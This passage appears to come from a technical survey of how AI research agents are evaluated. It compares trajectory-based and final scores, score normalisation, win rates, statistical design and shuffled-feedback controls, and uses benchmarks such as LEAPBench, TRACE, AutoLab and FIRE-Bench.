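The rank correlation between current and final scores was much weaker near the start of a run. After 10% of a run, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.47 across the 12 pairings. Halfway through, it exceeded 0.70 on 11 pairings and was 0.65 on the other. A trajectory score computed over only the first tenth of a planned run would therefore be a poor predictor of final rankings.

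Each attempt in Yang and Cao's experiment was a single reply from the model, which leaves out most of what a full agent does. In *AgentDiscover*, the agent reads the record of the whole search, writes its own tools and runs experiments before it submits anything. The researchers estimate that it would have placed first in seven past AtCoder programming contests, and they attribute its lead over fixed search algorithms largely to this work between submissions. An agent that tests its edits and discards bad ones before submitting would send the verifier fewer edits that crash. The differences between beam, tree and evolutionary search could then shrink, or other differences could replace them.

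*PrimeScientist* provides evidence that adaptive allocation also helps full coding agents. It keeps a tree of research plans and picks a branch with probability proportional to the branch's average score raised to a power α. α is 1 divided by the fraction of the token budget left, capped at 10. If two branches have averaged 0.8 and 0.6, it picks the better one 57% of the time at the start, 64% at the halfway point and 95% when a tenth of the budget remains. Fluid search has no such term, so its behavior doesn't depend on how many attempts remain.

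On 12 AI research tasks with equal token budgets, PrimeScientist's average reward was 10.3% higher than AutoResearch's and it used 50.6% fewer attempts, so it did better on both final quality and efficiency per attempt. If both systems spent their full budgets, PrimeScientist used about twice as many tokens per attempt, including planning. The efficiency gain would matter most where each attempt requires an expensive experiment.

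The verifier in Yang and Cao's experiment compiles a program, runs it and measures its speed, which is quick and cheap. Other studies would have to provide evidence on expensive tests, where Yang and Cao argue that efficiency matters most.

### Thirty tries at a simulated experiment

*LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for research where each try is expensive. Of its 55 tasks, 45 come from biology, such as adjusting cell culture conditions or a nanoparticle recipe, and ten come from randomized trials in education. A language model proposes a design, receives a single numerical score and tries again, up to 30 times.

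Instead of running laboratory experiments, the researchers trained a regression model on published results for each task. This model acts as a surrogate oracle, predicting the score an experiment would have given. The biology tasks draw on more than 2,700 data points from over 370 studies, an average of about 60 points per task. A regression model fitted to so few points can be wrong about untested designs, so a high score means only that the language model found a design with a high predicted score.

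*Introducing LEAPBench*, Pareto's own account of the benchmark, compares rankings of the models by best result and by the area under the best-so-far curve. The two rankings had different top models on 53% of the biology tasks, and in half of those cases the reordering reached third place or lower.

On many of the tasks where the two scores gave different winners, those winners finished within 1% of each other. The trajectory winner took a median of 7 iterations to reach its best result, and the final-score winner took 15. In a laboratory that runs one experiment a day, the difference would be about a week.

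When two runs finish almost level, the one with the higher AUC has nearly always risen sooner, since that is how it gets a larger area. Only the size of that gap is therefore informative, at eight experiments out of a possible 30. The near-ties also make the 53% less striking. A surrogate fitted to 60 points can't reliably distinguish designs whose predicted scores differ by 1%, so the final-score winner on such a task is close to arbitrary. To interpret the 53%, an evaluator would want to know how often the top model changes between two sets of repeated runs scored the same way.

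On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which covers twelve models including Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the best final score differs from the model with the best whole-run score on 25 of 55 tasks. A reader who saw only final scores would often pick a model that needs more experiments to do the same job.

### A classical optimizer and the effect of domain words

Pareto also ran GP-UCB, a standard statistical method that uses no language model. It fits a curve with error bars to the results so far, then tests the design where the top of the error bar is highest. To make the comparison fair, the language models received the same list of parameters, with no hint of what the numbers stood for.

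Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, beating GP-UCB on 64% of tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did worst at 11%. No model beat GP-UCB on significantly more than half of the tasks. With 55 tasks, the standard error for an even match is about 7 percentage points, so 64% is only about two standard errors above half, and it is the highest of several results. Using feedback alone, these models were at best about as good as an old algorithm that needs little compute.

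The models' advantage should come from knowing the science. Pareto tested this by giving them the same tasks with and without the scientific terms. The terms helped on the education tasks, where the common view in the literature was right, but hurt more often than they helped on the biology tasks. Pareto also examined six biology tasks on which the most commonly published setting was not the best one. The models found the best setting on these tasks more often without the terms. With the terms, they kept proposing the popular setting even after the scores favored other settings.

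Background knowledge can also help early in a search, as intended, while barely changing the final score. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes tests on tuning the training settings of neural networks. Two language-model methods, Sara and LLAMBO, read a description of the problem and immediately searched the region where an experienced practitioner would look. Ax, a classical optimizer without the description, needed several attempts to find that region. By the end, all three performed very similarly.

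The two results are consistent if a description mainly determines where a search begins. Good prior knowledge raises the AUC but has little effect on the final score when the budget is large enough for searches without it to catch up. Misleading knowledge can lower both if the model keeps relying on it. Evaluators who report only final scores will tend to understate the value of prior knowledge on easy tasks. They also can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model learned quickly from feedback or started with the answer.

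### Training a model on its trajectory score

Pareto also tested whether a model can be trained to search more efficiently. It used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in its comparison, on more than 5,000 recorded runs from 29 biology tasks, with the trajectory score as the reward. The trained model searched more efficiently on 14 of 21 tasks it had not seen, including some in education.

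If training had no effect, and each task were equally likely to improve or get worse, 14 or more of the 21 tasks would improve about 9% of the time. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that training helped. The starting model also had a lot of room to improve, and a model that already matches GP-UCB might gain less.

### When one method leads by both measures

Muthyala and colleagues report a case of near-complete agreement between the two kinds of score. Their algorithm, TRACE, uses a statistical model to choose which molecules to test, considering only those similar to a current reference, usually the best molecule found so far. It widens this range after a series of successes and narrows it after a series of failures. They compared TRACE with six other methods on six design tasks, with five runs each, and ranked the seven methods within each of the 30 combinations of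 task and run.

| Method | Mean rank by AUC | Mean rank by final score |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| SMILES-GA | 2.93 | 2.33 |
| REINVENT4 | 3.07 | 3.97 |
| Graph-GA | 4.33 | 4.20 |
| STONED-SELFIES | 4.97 | 4.53 |
| GP-BO + Graph-GA | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| LOL-BO | 5.93 | 6.20 |

The seven methods rank in the same order by final score and by whole-run score. TRACE leads on both because it was ahead for most of the run. On three of the six tasks, it matched its strongest rival's final score with only about half of the budget. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that writes reward functions for training simulated robot hands. After 64 of its 128 attempts, the agent's average score was already above every rival's final score at each of three levels of task difficulty.

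SMILES-GA and REINVENT4 are almost tied by AUC, at 2.93 and 3.07, but 1.64 ranks apart by final score, a difference the order alone doesn't show. REINVENT4 tends to do better early and SMILES-GA late. A user choosing between them has to decide how many molecules the project can test, which isn't necessary when choosing TRACE.

Averaging also hides disagreements that are common on single tasks. *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (2026) compares classical optimizers on five mathematical test functions and finds that rankings by AUC and by final result differ on three of them. On one, Branin, the method with the best final result had the worst AUC. Yet averaged over all five functions, the two rankings still went in the same direction. TRACE's mean ranks therefore describe which method is generally good, while LEAPBench's 53% describes how often the choice of measure decides the winner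 of a single task.

### Where the rankings part

The clearest disagreements have one of three sources. One is a lack of headroom: many methods end near the same ceiling, so tiny differences or luck decide the final ranking. *BBOmix* (2026), a benchmark for tuning models of biological data, ran each method 30 times. With enough budget, all the optimizers reach similar final values on a task, but they differ a good deal early on. On such tasks, the AUC provides most of the information. But on the easiest tasks, such as hash_join, every policy reaches the ceiling almost immediately, so neither measure separates them.

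Late breakthroughs produce the opposite problem. Muthyala and colleagues used TRACE to make an iron-based catalyst more resistant to losing its iron. Each test was a long quantum-mechanical calculation, and the run was limited to eight rounds of ten tests. The score measured the energy needed to remove the iron, and the starting molecule scored 0.42 electronvolts. The best result was about 0.52 after one round and 0.88 after two, then stayed near 0.9 until the end of round six. It rose to 1.44 in round seven and 2.59 in round eight.

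The average of the best result over the eight rounds is about 1.13, or 44% of the final value, so the convergence ratio is poor. A rule that stopped the campaign after three flat rounds would have returned 0.9. The algorithm that led the benchmark on AUC was therefore slow here, and its final score describes what it achieved much more usefully. This was a single run with no competing method, so we cannot tell whether a faster search existed.

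Final scores and whole-run scores disagree on crash-prone tasks because progress comes late and unevenly. On regex_engine, Yang and Cao's policies reached high scores only gradually, so their final scores resemble those on some easy tasks, but their convergence ratios are much lower. Crashes also make results depend more on luck, because one early working edit can determine how much of the budget goes to productive work. Evaluators should expect to need more repeated runs on these tasks before the rankings by either measure are stable.

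### A fast search of a fixed space

Fluid search scored 0.780 relative to ceilings from the experiment itself. Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote every proposal for all the policies, so the ceiling on each task is the best result that model happened to reach. If the best solution requires an idea the model never proposes, no policy in the comparison could find it, and the ceiling would not reflect it.

In an extreme case where every policy reaches 0.6 on its first attempt and stays there, the normalized AUC is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, a perfect result. If another system later reaches 1.0 with a new idea, the divisor becomes 1.0 and the same runs' normalized AUC falls to 0.6, although their speed hasn't changed.

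Yang and Cao saw a hint of this limit in their own data, where even the strongest policies stopped improving on several tasks. They suggest the model may be unable to invent the building block it needs to make further progress, and call this the vocabulary gap. Their *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) develops the idea. A system that closed the gap would turn what it observes into new concepts and keep them for later use, instead of recombining the ones it already has.

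A plateau can also mean that the program is already close to the fastest possible. Changing the model helps to tell the two apart. If every policy stalls at the same point with one model and a different model goes past it, the first model was the limit. One example in Gupta and colleagues' records is the Heilbronn triangle problem, which involves placing points so that no three form a small triangle. With Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, the best of five greedy runs averaged 24.5%, and the best adaptive schedules raised that by about 11 points, to about 36%. With GPT-OSS-20B, greedy search averaged 91.3%, about 67 points higher than with Qwen2.5-3B, although each run had a fifth as many attempts.

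Sometimes the designers deliberately limit the search space. In the catalyst search, every candidate had to keep the iron atom and the nitrogen atoms around it. That restriction makes chemical sense, but it meant TRACE could not find any better catalyst that lacked this core, however efficiently it searched.

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in autonomous research agents, which they say have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue the nearest improvement. In their system, one agent writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and another tests it. The system records whether the test met its planned criteria separately from whether the score rose, so a well-run experiment that doesn't set a record still counts as complete. A best-so-far curve would show that experiment as a flat step.

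The verifier also determines the search space. Yang and Cao's verifier rewards an idea only if it immediately makes the program faster. Ideas that prove useful only in later work fall into what they call the verifier gap, and they propose letting the verifier change along with the system's ideas. That would complicate trajectory scores, because R(n) is a maximum over scores on one scale. If the scale changed at attempt 200, an evaluator would have to rescore the earlier attempts before interpreting the curve.

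## Comparing agents fairly across different tasks

Fluid search's score of 0.780 is an average over 12 very different programs. Saving a second means little on a program that runs for minutes and is impossible on one that takes a tenth of a second, so an evaluator has to convert the results to a common scale before averaging them. The choice of scale and the way of averaging can each change which agent ranks first.

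### From seconds to scores

The usual method uses two anchors, the results of a baseline and of a reference solution. Let m be a program's running time, m_B the baseline's and m_R the reference's. The linear score is

s = (m_B − m) / (m_B − m_R)

The baseline scores 0 and the reference 1. Xu and colleagues use this formula for AutoLab tasks whose quality measure has natural limits. For speed tasks they use logarithms:

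s = ½ × log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R)

The factor of ½ gives the reference a score of 0.5. A score of 1 requires the square of the reference's speedup, so if the reference is 10 times as fast as the baseline, a program has to be 100 times as fast as the baseline. Both formulas raise scores below 0 to 0 and lower scores above 1 to 1. The table uses a baseline time of 100 seconds and a reference time of 10 seconds.

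| Running time | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90 seconds | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 50 seconds | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 20 seconds | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 10 seconds | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 seconds | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1 second | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear scale gives equal credit for every second saved, so cutting the time from 100 seconds to 20 earns most of the score. On the logarithmic scale, each halving of the time earns 0.15, whether from 100 seconds to 50 or from 20 to 10.

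The cutoff also gives the same score to all programs that beat the reference. On flash_attention, Claude Opus 4.6's program ran in 18 milliseconds, and those from Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 took between 50 and 80, compared with 100 for the reference. A linear scale would give all four a 1, while the logarithmic formula gives Claude 0.93 and the others between 0.55 and 0.67.

The best scale depends on the purpose. Someone who pays for each second of running time cares about seconds saved, while someone studying research ability may prefer the logarithmic scale if each further doubling of speed is about as hard as the last.

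If a benchmark averages logarithmic and linear scores together, the average also depends on how many tasks of each kind it contains. An agent that exactly matches the human expert gets 0.5 on a logarithmic task and 1 on a linear one.

The anchors also depend on the hardware. Xu and colleagues calibrated theirs for the machines that run the benchmark. If an evaluator kept the old anchors on a machine twice as fast, the unchanged 100-second program would take 50 seconds and score 0.15.

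### How the scale can reverse an AUC ranking

Suppose run E gets the program down to 50 seconds on its first attempt and doesn't improve on its second, while run F gets it to 90 seconds on its first attempt and 20 on its second.

| Measure | Run E (50, 50) | Run F (90, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, linear scale | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| AUC, logarithmic scale | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Final score, linear scale | 0.56 | 0.89 |
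| Final score, logarithmic scale | 0.15 | 0.35 |

F has the better final score on both scales, but E has the higher AUC on the linear scale and F has the higher AUC on the logarithmic one. Every scale that rewards faster programs ranks two final results on the same task in the same order, unless a cutoff makes them tie, but the order of two averages can depend on the scale. The linear AUC ranks the runs by the arithmetic mean of their program times, which is 50 seconds for E and 55 for F. The logarithmic AUC ranks them by the geometric mean, which is 50 seconds for E and about 42 for F.

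Like a disagreement between final score and AUC, this reversal is possible only because the curves cross.

The choice of scale can also change which agent has the better average over repeated runs. Suppose one agent's final times in two runs are 50 and 50, and another's are 90 and 20. The first agent has the better average on a linear scale, but the second does on a logarithmic scale. An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing any results and publish the raw times, so that readers can check whether a small lead holds on other scales.

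### Scales that depend on the contenders

Some tasks have no expert solution to serve as an anchor. Yang and Cao use the task's ceiling, R*, instead:

normalized AUC = AUC / R*

This formula needs no human reference, but a new system that raises the ceiling lowers every other system's score and can change their ranking. In the invented example below, X and Y compete on two tasks, and then Z joins them. The first two columns of numbers are AUCs, and for simplicity each task's R* equals the highest AUC on it.

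| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Normalized average without Z | Normalized average with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.833 | 0.700 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Z | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | 0.583 |

Adding Z moves X from behind Y to ahead of it, although neither X nor Y has changed. Z raised the ceiling on task 1, which shrank Y's lead there, but did not change the ceiling on task 2. Freezing the ceilings and publishing their values prevents such shifts.

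The scale from random choice (0) to the best statistical method (1) in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* is

normalized AUC = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_best − AUC_random)

where AUC_best belongs to the statistical method that did best on that dataset. A negative score is worse than chance, and one above 1 beats the statistical method. The formula becomes unstable when the anchors are close together. If random choice gets 0.50 and the best method 0.52, an agent with 0.54 scores 2.0 and one with 0.46 scores −2.0, and either could dominate an average over seven datasets. Noise in the anchors also affects every score that uses them, so the researchers ran the statistical methods 75 times and the language models only 15.

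When a dataset already contains every answer, an evaluator can compute how well a perfect chooser would have done. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) uses data from completed CRISPR screens. These experiments switch off thousands of genes one at a time to find the hits, the few genes that affect a cell in a particular way. The paper divides an agent's AUC by the AUC of an oracle that picks all the hits first. Its main score is the enrichment factor, the number of hits the agent finds divided by the number that random choice would find. If 2% of genes are hits, 1,000 random picks find about 20, so an agent that finds 100 with the same number of picks has an enrichment factor of about 5.

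Edwards and colleagues count invented gene names and unused picks as failures, but don't penalize an agent for naming a real gene that the original screen left out. The largest possible enrichment still varies between screens. If an agent picks 1,000 of 20,000 genes, the maximum is 20 when 2% of the genes are hits and 10 when 10% are, so an enrichment of 8 is middling on the first screen and excellent on the second.

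### Averages, ranks and win rates

With every task on one scale, the simplest summary is the mean. One task with a wide spread of scores can decide a mean, so Xu and colleagues also report a head-to-head win rate, which they call Dominance:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of tasks × number of opponents)

Claude Opus 4.6 led AutoLab with a win rate of 0.93 against the other ten main models. Further down, the mean and the win rate rank some models differently. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a higher mean than GLM-5 (0.45 vs. 0.43) but a lower win rate (0.53 vs. 0.57), and GPT-5.4 has a higher mean than Grok 4.20 (0.36 vs. 0.35) but a lower win rate (0.39 vs. 0.42).

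An average rank contains the same information as a win rate. With M agents, and with tied agents sharing the average of their places,

average rank = 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − win rate)

Claude's win rate of 0.93 among 11 models corresponds to an average rank of 1.7. TRACE's average rank of 1.73 by AUC among seven molecular-design methods corresponds to a win rate of 0.88.

Win rates ignore the size of a win. An agent that slightly beats a consistent rival on nine tasks and fails completely on the tenth still has a win rate of 0.9. The rate also depends on which agents are compared, because adding a near-copy of a strong agent gives a second loss to every agent the original beats.

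Xu and colleagues consider the win rate largely insensitive to how each task is scored. That holds for single results, which keep their order on any scale. But they compare averages of three runs, and a change of scale can reorder averages. For example, times of 50 and 50 have a lower average than times of 90 and 20, but a higher average on a log scale.

### How many tasks and how many runs

Two agents' averages can differ because one agent is better, because one had lucky runs or because the tasks happened to suit one of them. A bootstrap estimates the combined effect of luck and task choice. For a benchmark with seven tasks and 15 runs of each, a computer draws seven tasks at random, allowing repeats, then draws 15 runs from each drawn task in the same way and computes the average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval. The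 biochemical study resamples datasets, models, levels of context and runs, in that order.

The order matters because 15 runs on one task aren't 15 independent pieces of evidence about other tasks. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of an agent's lead between tasks and σ_S the standard deviation between runs on the same task. With T tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average lead is

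√(σ_T² / T + σ_S² / (T × K))

The table takes both standard deviations to be 0.2.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tasks, 3 runs each | 21 | 0.087 |
| 7 tasks, 15 runs each | 105 | 0.078 |
| 35 tasks, 3 runs each | 105 | 0.039 |

Five times as many runs on the same seven tasks barely reduce the error, but spreading those runs over 35 tasks halves it. An evaluator who treated the 105 runs on seven tasks as independent would report an error of 0.028, when the actual error is almost three times as large.

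A sign-flip test avoids that mistake by counting each task once. If two agents were equally good, each task's difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) tested an effect on six cases, which allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. All six differences were positive, which is one pattern in 64, so p = 0.016. That is the lowest p-value six cases can produce in a one-sided test, however many runs each case has.

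### What to hold fixed

Fixing all the parts of a system but one means different things for different comparisons.

| To compare | Hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Models | Scaffold, prompts, tools, verifier, tasks, budget |
| Scaffolds | Exact model version and its settings, verifier, tasks, budget |
| Search policies | Model, prompt, verifier, tasks, budget, number of candidates kept, number of attempts running at once |

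The last two conditions for search policies are how many candidates a policy keeps and how many attempts it runs at once. A policy that keeps more candidates has more to choose from, so Yang and Cao gave every policy the same limit. Their software also ran up to 32 proposals and tests at once. This saves time without using more attempts, but a policy may have to choose its next attempt before it knows the results of 31 others. A policy that learns from each result would look better if it ran one attempt at a time.

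*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that a model chooses each action based on the context its scaffold provides, so it can correct a mistake only if the scaffold feeds the error back to it. Two studies that run the same model in different scaffolds are therefore testing different agents, which is why evaluators should fix the scaffold and publish it.

Using the same scaffold for every model can still favor some models over others, as when the ranking of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 reversed between AutoLab's scaffolds. A ranking from one scaffold may therefore not hold in another, and running each model in at least two helps show how widely it holds.

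### Baselines and controls

Comparing agents with baselines shows whether the best of them is any good, which a ranking of the agents alone doesn't. Random choice shows what result luck alone would produce. A classical optimizer shows whether the language model adds anything to a method that needs little compute. GP-UCB served this purpose in Pareto's LEAPBench.

A baseline also needs sensible settings. Chan and Mora Jimenez had DeepSeek V4 Pro choose training settings for a neural network that predicts physical processes, with 20 trials per run. They compared it with TPE, a classical optimizer that by default makes its first ten proposals at random. Because that would have used half the trials, they cut the random start to five. In a separate test on two of their 12 cases, they gave TPE all ten random proposals and 25 trials in total.

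The language model's error was lower than random search's in all 36 matched runs and lower than TPE's in 35, and it stayed ahead in the separate test. But it had read a description of the equation, which TPE can't use. Its typical first proposal, made before it had seen any results, beat 91.7% of random proposals, so it had much of its advantage before the search began.

To find out where an agent's advantage comes from, an evaluator can remove one possible source at a time. Hiding the scientific terms tests how much the advantage depends on the model's prior knowledge, and hiding or shuffling the results tests whether the model learns from them.

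### Five models on seven biochemical problems

The biochemical study combines several of these controls. Its five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The seven datasets cover protein variants, reaction conditions, small peptides, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts, and each contains between 301 and 159,129 possible experiments. Each run had ten rounds of three to ten experiments, and the researchers looked up the outcomes in published data.

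The models were tested with three levels of context. The full version gave the chemicals' real names and properties. The middle version gave the properties but replaced most names with generic labels. The blind version gave the options unrelated names, such as types of car and tree, and did not reveal that the problem involved chemistry. The models also worked in three setups: answering directly, reasoning first, or reasoning with a tool that ran the same statistical methods they were compared with.

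No combination of setup and context decisively beat the average of four standard statistical methods. A follow-up ran each condition ten times and scaled AUC so that 1 was the score of the best statistical method on each dataset. The reasoning models' average had a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.82 with full context and 0.63 to 0.77 with none, both well above chance. Results varied a lot between datasets, and with full context the models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven, the solar-cell materials and the peptides.

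On average, full context helped about as much as one extra round of experiments, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.6 rounds. It did harm in one case, a reaction whose best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its selections when blind and in 5.6% with full context, where it mostly chose X-Phos, a much more widely published ligand.

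The middle level of context also exposed memorization. On an eighth dataset, of perovskite crystals, every model proposed one of the three best candidates in its first round, but the models stopped doing so when names were replaced with labels. The researchers took this as a sign that the models remembered the published answers, and dropped the dataset from the main results.

To see how the models used new data, the researchers had another language model read each reasoning trace and estimate the probability the agent gave to each option being part of the best candidate. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it could, it would already have changed its mind. So, averaged over many runs, the movement in its beliefs equals the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities π at each step, and uncertainty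 is 1 − Σπ².

Suppose an agent gives two options 50% each, moves to 90% and 10% after one result, and returns to 50% each after the next. Its movement is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and its uncertainty hasn't fallen, so its excess movement is 0.64. If an agent goes from 50% to certainty, its movement is 0.5 and its uncertainty falls by 0.5, so it has no excess movement. One run can show an excess by chance, but a positive average over many runs means the agent overreacts.

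Errors in the estimated probabilities also look like movement. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this effect and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent, which then showed almost no excess movement. After the correction, all five models still overreacted to new data at every level of context on all six datasets where the method could be applied. Their first revision was about three times as large as later ones.

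The models also explored too little. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet their choices stayed close to candidates they had already tried. Among the statistical methods, only directed evolution, which changes one component of the best candidate so far, stayed closer. Telling the models to consider the whole search space did not significantly change how novel or varied their choices were. Deleting the list of past results from the agent's prompt, so that it could use the data only through the statistical tool, made it explore more.

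Deleting that list had no clear effect on scores, though. The researchers suggest that staying close to known results may help on some datasets and hurt on others. The evidence that these models explore less than statistical methods is therefore much stronger than the evidence that exploring more would help them.

### Shuffled results

An agent that reacts to data may still gain nothing from it. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with an existing agent that chooses which genes to switch off in cells. On each of five datasets, the agent chose 128 genes per round for five rounds, looking for genes with a strong effect (hits). In the control, the agent's past results were shuffled so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome. The table gives the average number of hits over the five datasets, where random choice finds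 30.3.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Shuffling the feedback didn't hurt any of the models. The two small open models did little or no better than random choice, so they had hardly any skill to lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more informative because it found far more hits than random choice, and shuffling didn't reduce that number. Its advantage must have come from prior knowledge of genes. The abstract of the conference version limits the conclusion to open models.

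Gupta, Hartford and Liu also report that classical methods outperformed the agent when they used the same model's internal representation of each gene. This depends on how the results are summarized. With Llama's representations, a Gaussian process (the kind of model inside GP-UCB) averaged 50.1 hits to the agent's 36.5. But it found 147.8 hits on one dataset, and it beat the agent on only two of the five. A simpler method, linear UCB, averaged 45.2 hits and beat the agent on three.

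The paper's own method has the language model name a few promising genes, then fills the batch with their nearest untested neighbors in a map of gene similarity. With Claude Sonnet 4, it averaged 90.7 hits. With random genes in place of the model's choices and the same neighbor rule, it averaged 48.1. The map and rule alone found about 18 more hits than purely random selection, and the model's knowledge added 43 more.

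Later studies with newer models mostly find that feedback matters. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran 800 searches for genes that change the appearance of cells. Each search tested 1,000 of about 8,000 genes over ten rounds, and each condition had ten searches for each of ten visible features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 20.4 hits without feedback, 29.3 with feedback and 18.4 with shuffled feedback. Random choice found 11.0. They averaged the ten searches for each feature before testing the difference across the ten features, which keeps repeated runs from counting as extra evidence.

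With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain from feedback was only 1.7 hits and not significant. About 45% of the genes the model proposed were not in the library, and the software replaced them with random ones, so the model may have learned something it could not act on. The scaffold also lists the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so the scaffold does some of the learning attributed to the model.

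The type of control also affects the comparison. Shuffled results can mislead an agent that relies on them, as the fall from 20.4 to 18.4 suggests, so comparing true with shuffled feedback may overstate how much the agent learned. Edwards and colleagues instead kept the list of tested genes and left out the outcomes, which lowered the performance of every language model they tested. Their own small model, which they had trained on 1,349 old screens to respond to results, gained considerably more from the outcomes than any language model did.

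The biochemical study suggests another interpretation of the shuffling result. Its models choose candidates near those already in their prompt, and shuffling the outcomes doesn't change which candidates the prompt contains. An agent could therefore depend heavily on its history and still perform about the same after a shuffle.

Chan and Mora Jimenez avoided this problem by looking at the agent's next choice instead of its score. They paused a search, reassigned the past scores among the settings already tried, and asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for its next proposal. The proposal changed more than it did in a control that only rewrote the same scores in scientific notation. The difference was about as large as switching one of 12 settings, such as the loss function. They note that this doesn't show the response was sensible or improved the result.

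Two further studies found no clear benefit. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared repeated feedback with a single recommendation from the model on 36 protein datasets. The difference on its main ranking measure was −0.011, with an interval from −0.028 to +0.007. This rules out a large gain but doesn't prove the two are equal.

*FGSS-BO* (2026) describes an optimizer in which a language model keeps a running summary of what has worked. On a task involving retinal cells grown from stem cells, the version whose summary used true results had a slightly better final score than the version whose summary used shuffled results, but a slightly worse AUC. With six paired runs, the intervals for both differences include zero, so the test can't show whether the summary helps.

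## Judging research that has no single score

A search for genes is easy to score because every pick is either a hit or a miss, but a theory or research paper is harder. A best-so-far curve needs a score for each attempt, on one scale, during the run. But an agent studying an open question usually submits one paper at the end, and an expert may need hours to check it.

Scoring drafts along the way wouldn't help much. The judge would usually be a language model, whose scores vary by chance, so the best-so-far curve would rise even if the drafts didn't improve, as it does with noisy test scores.

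Research can also progress by ruling claims out. Suppose an agent has a theory with three claims and runs an experiment that refutes one. The theory is now smaller and the agent knows more, but a curve that can never fall can't show this. Yang and colleagues add that a negative result may save months of work and that a failed replication may cast doubt on the effect itself, so the final answer alone is a poor guide to what a run achieved.

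When research has no single score, evaluators compare the finished product with a reference, such as published findings, rules they invented, conditions set by an expert, or general standards of evidence.

### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents research questions that published papers have already answered. The 30 core tasks come from 2024 and 2025 papers on how language models behave. A language model breaks each paper into a tree, with the overall question at the top and single experiments at the bottom. The researchers pick the experiment behind a main figure and give the agent the broader question one level above it. The agent also gets the datasets and evaluation criteria, but not the original design or result.

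One task is to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The published result is a U-shaped curve, with the highest accuracy when the information is at the start or end.

To score an answer, a language model splits both the agent's conclusion and the paper's finding into single claims and checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

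F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.55. The table gives averages on a 100-point scale over three runs of each task, with F1 computed before averaging.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 | $12.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 | $2.21 |
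| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 | $10.74 |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 | $8.90 |

These runs date mainly from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The variation between runs is a more lasting reason for caution. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which matches two runs scoring 100 and one scoring 0, so a single run could have given either score.

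Agents did worst where the question needed a controlled comparison. One study tested whether language models give different medical predictions for patients of different races. It removed every racial indicator from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other hints about the patient, so they couldn't tell whether the label or the hints had caused a difference. Two of the four agents scored zero in all three runs.

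Scoring against a published paper can penalize an agent for a valid finding that the paper missed. Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unsupported claims to see how often that happened. Between 76% and 95% of them, depending on the agent, contradicted the paper or didn't address the question, and at most 11% were plausible alternatives. This sorting assumes that the paper is right whenever it and the agent disagree.

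A model may also remember the paper from its training. Wang and colleagues compared results on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. Each group had one to eight tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Finding the rules of an invented world

Benchmarks can use invented rules so that a system can't rely on remembered answers. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that differ from those on Earth. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), an agent called Albert uses three to six simulated instruments to explore a world for up to 24 hours, then submits a theory.

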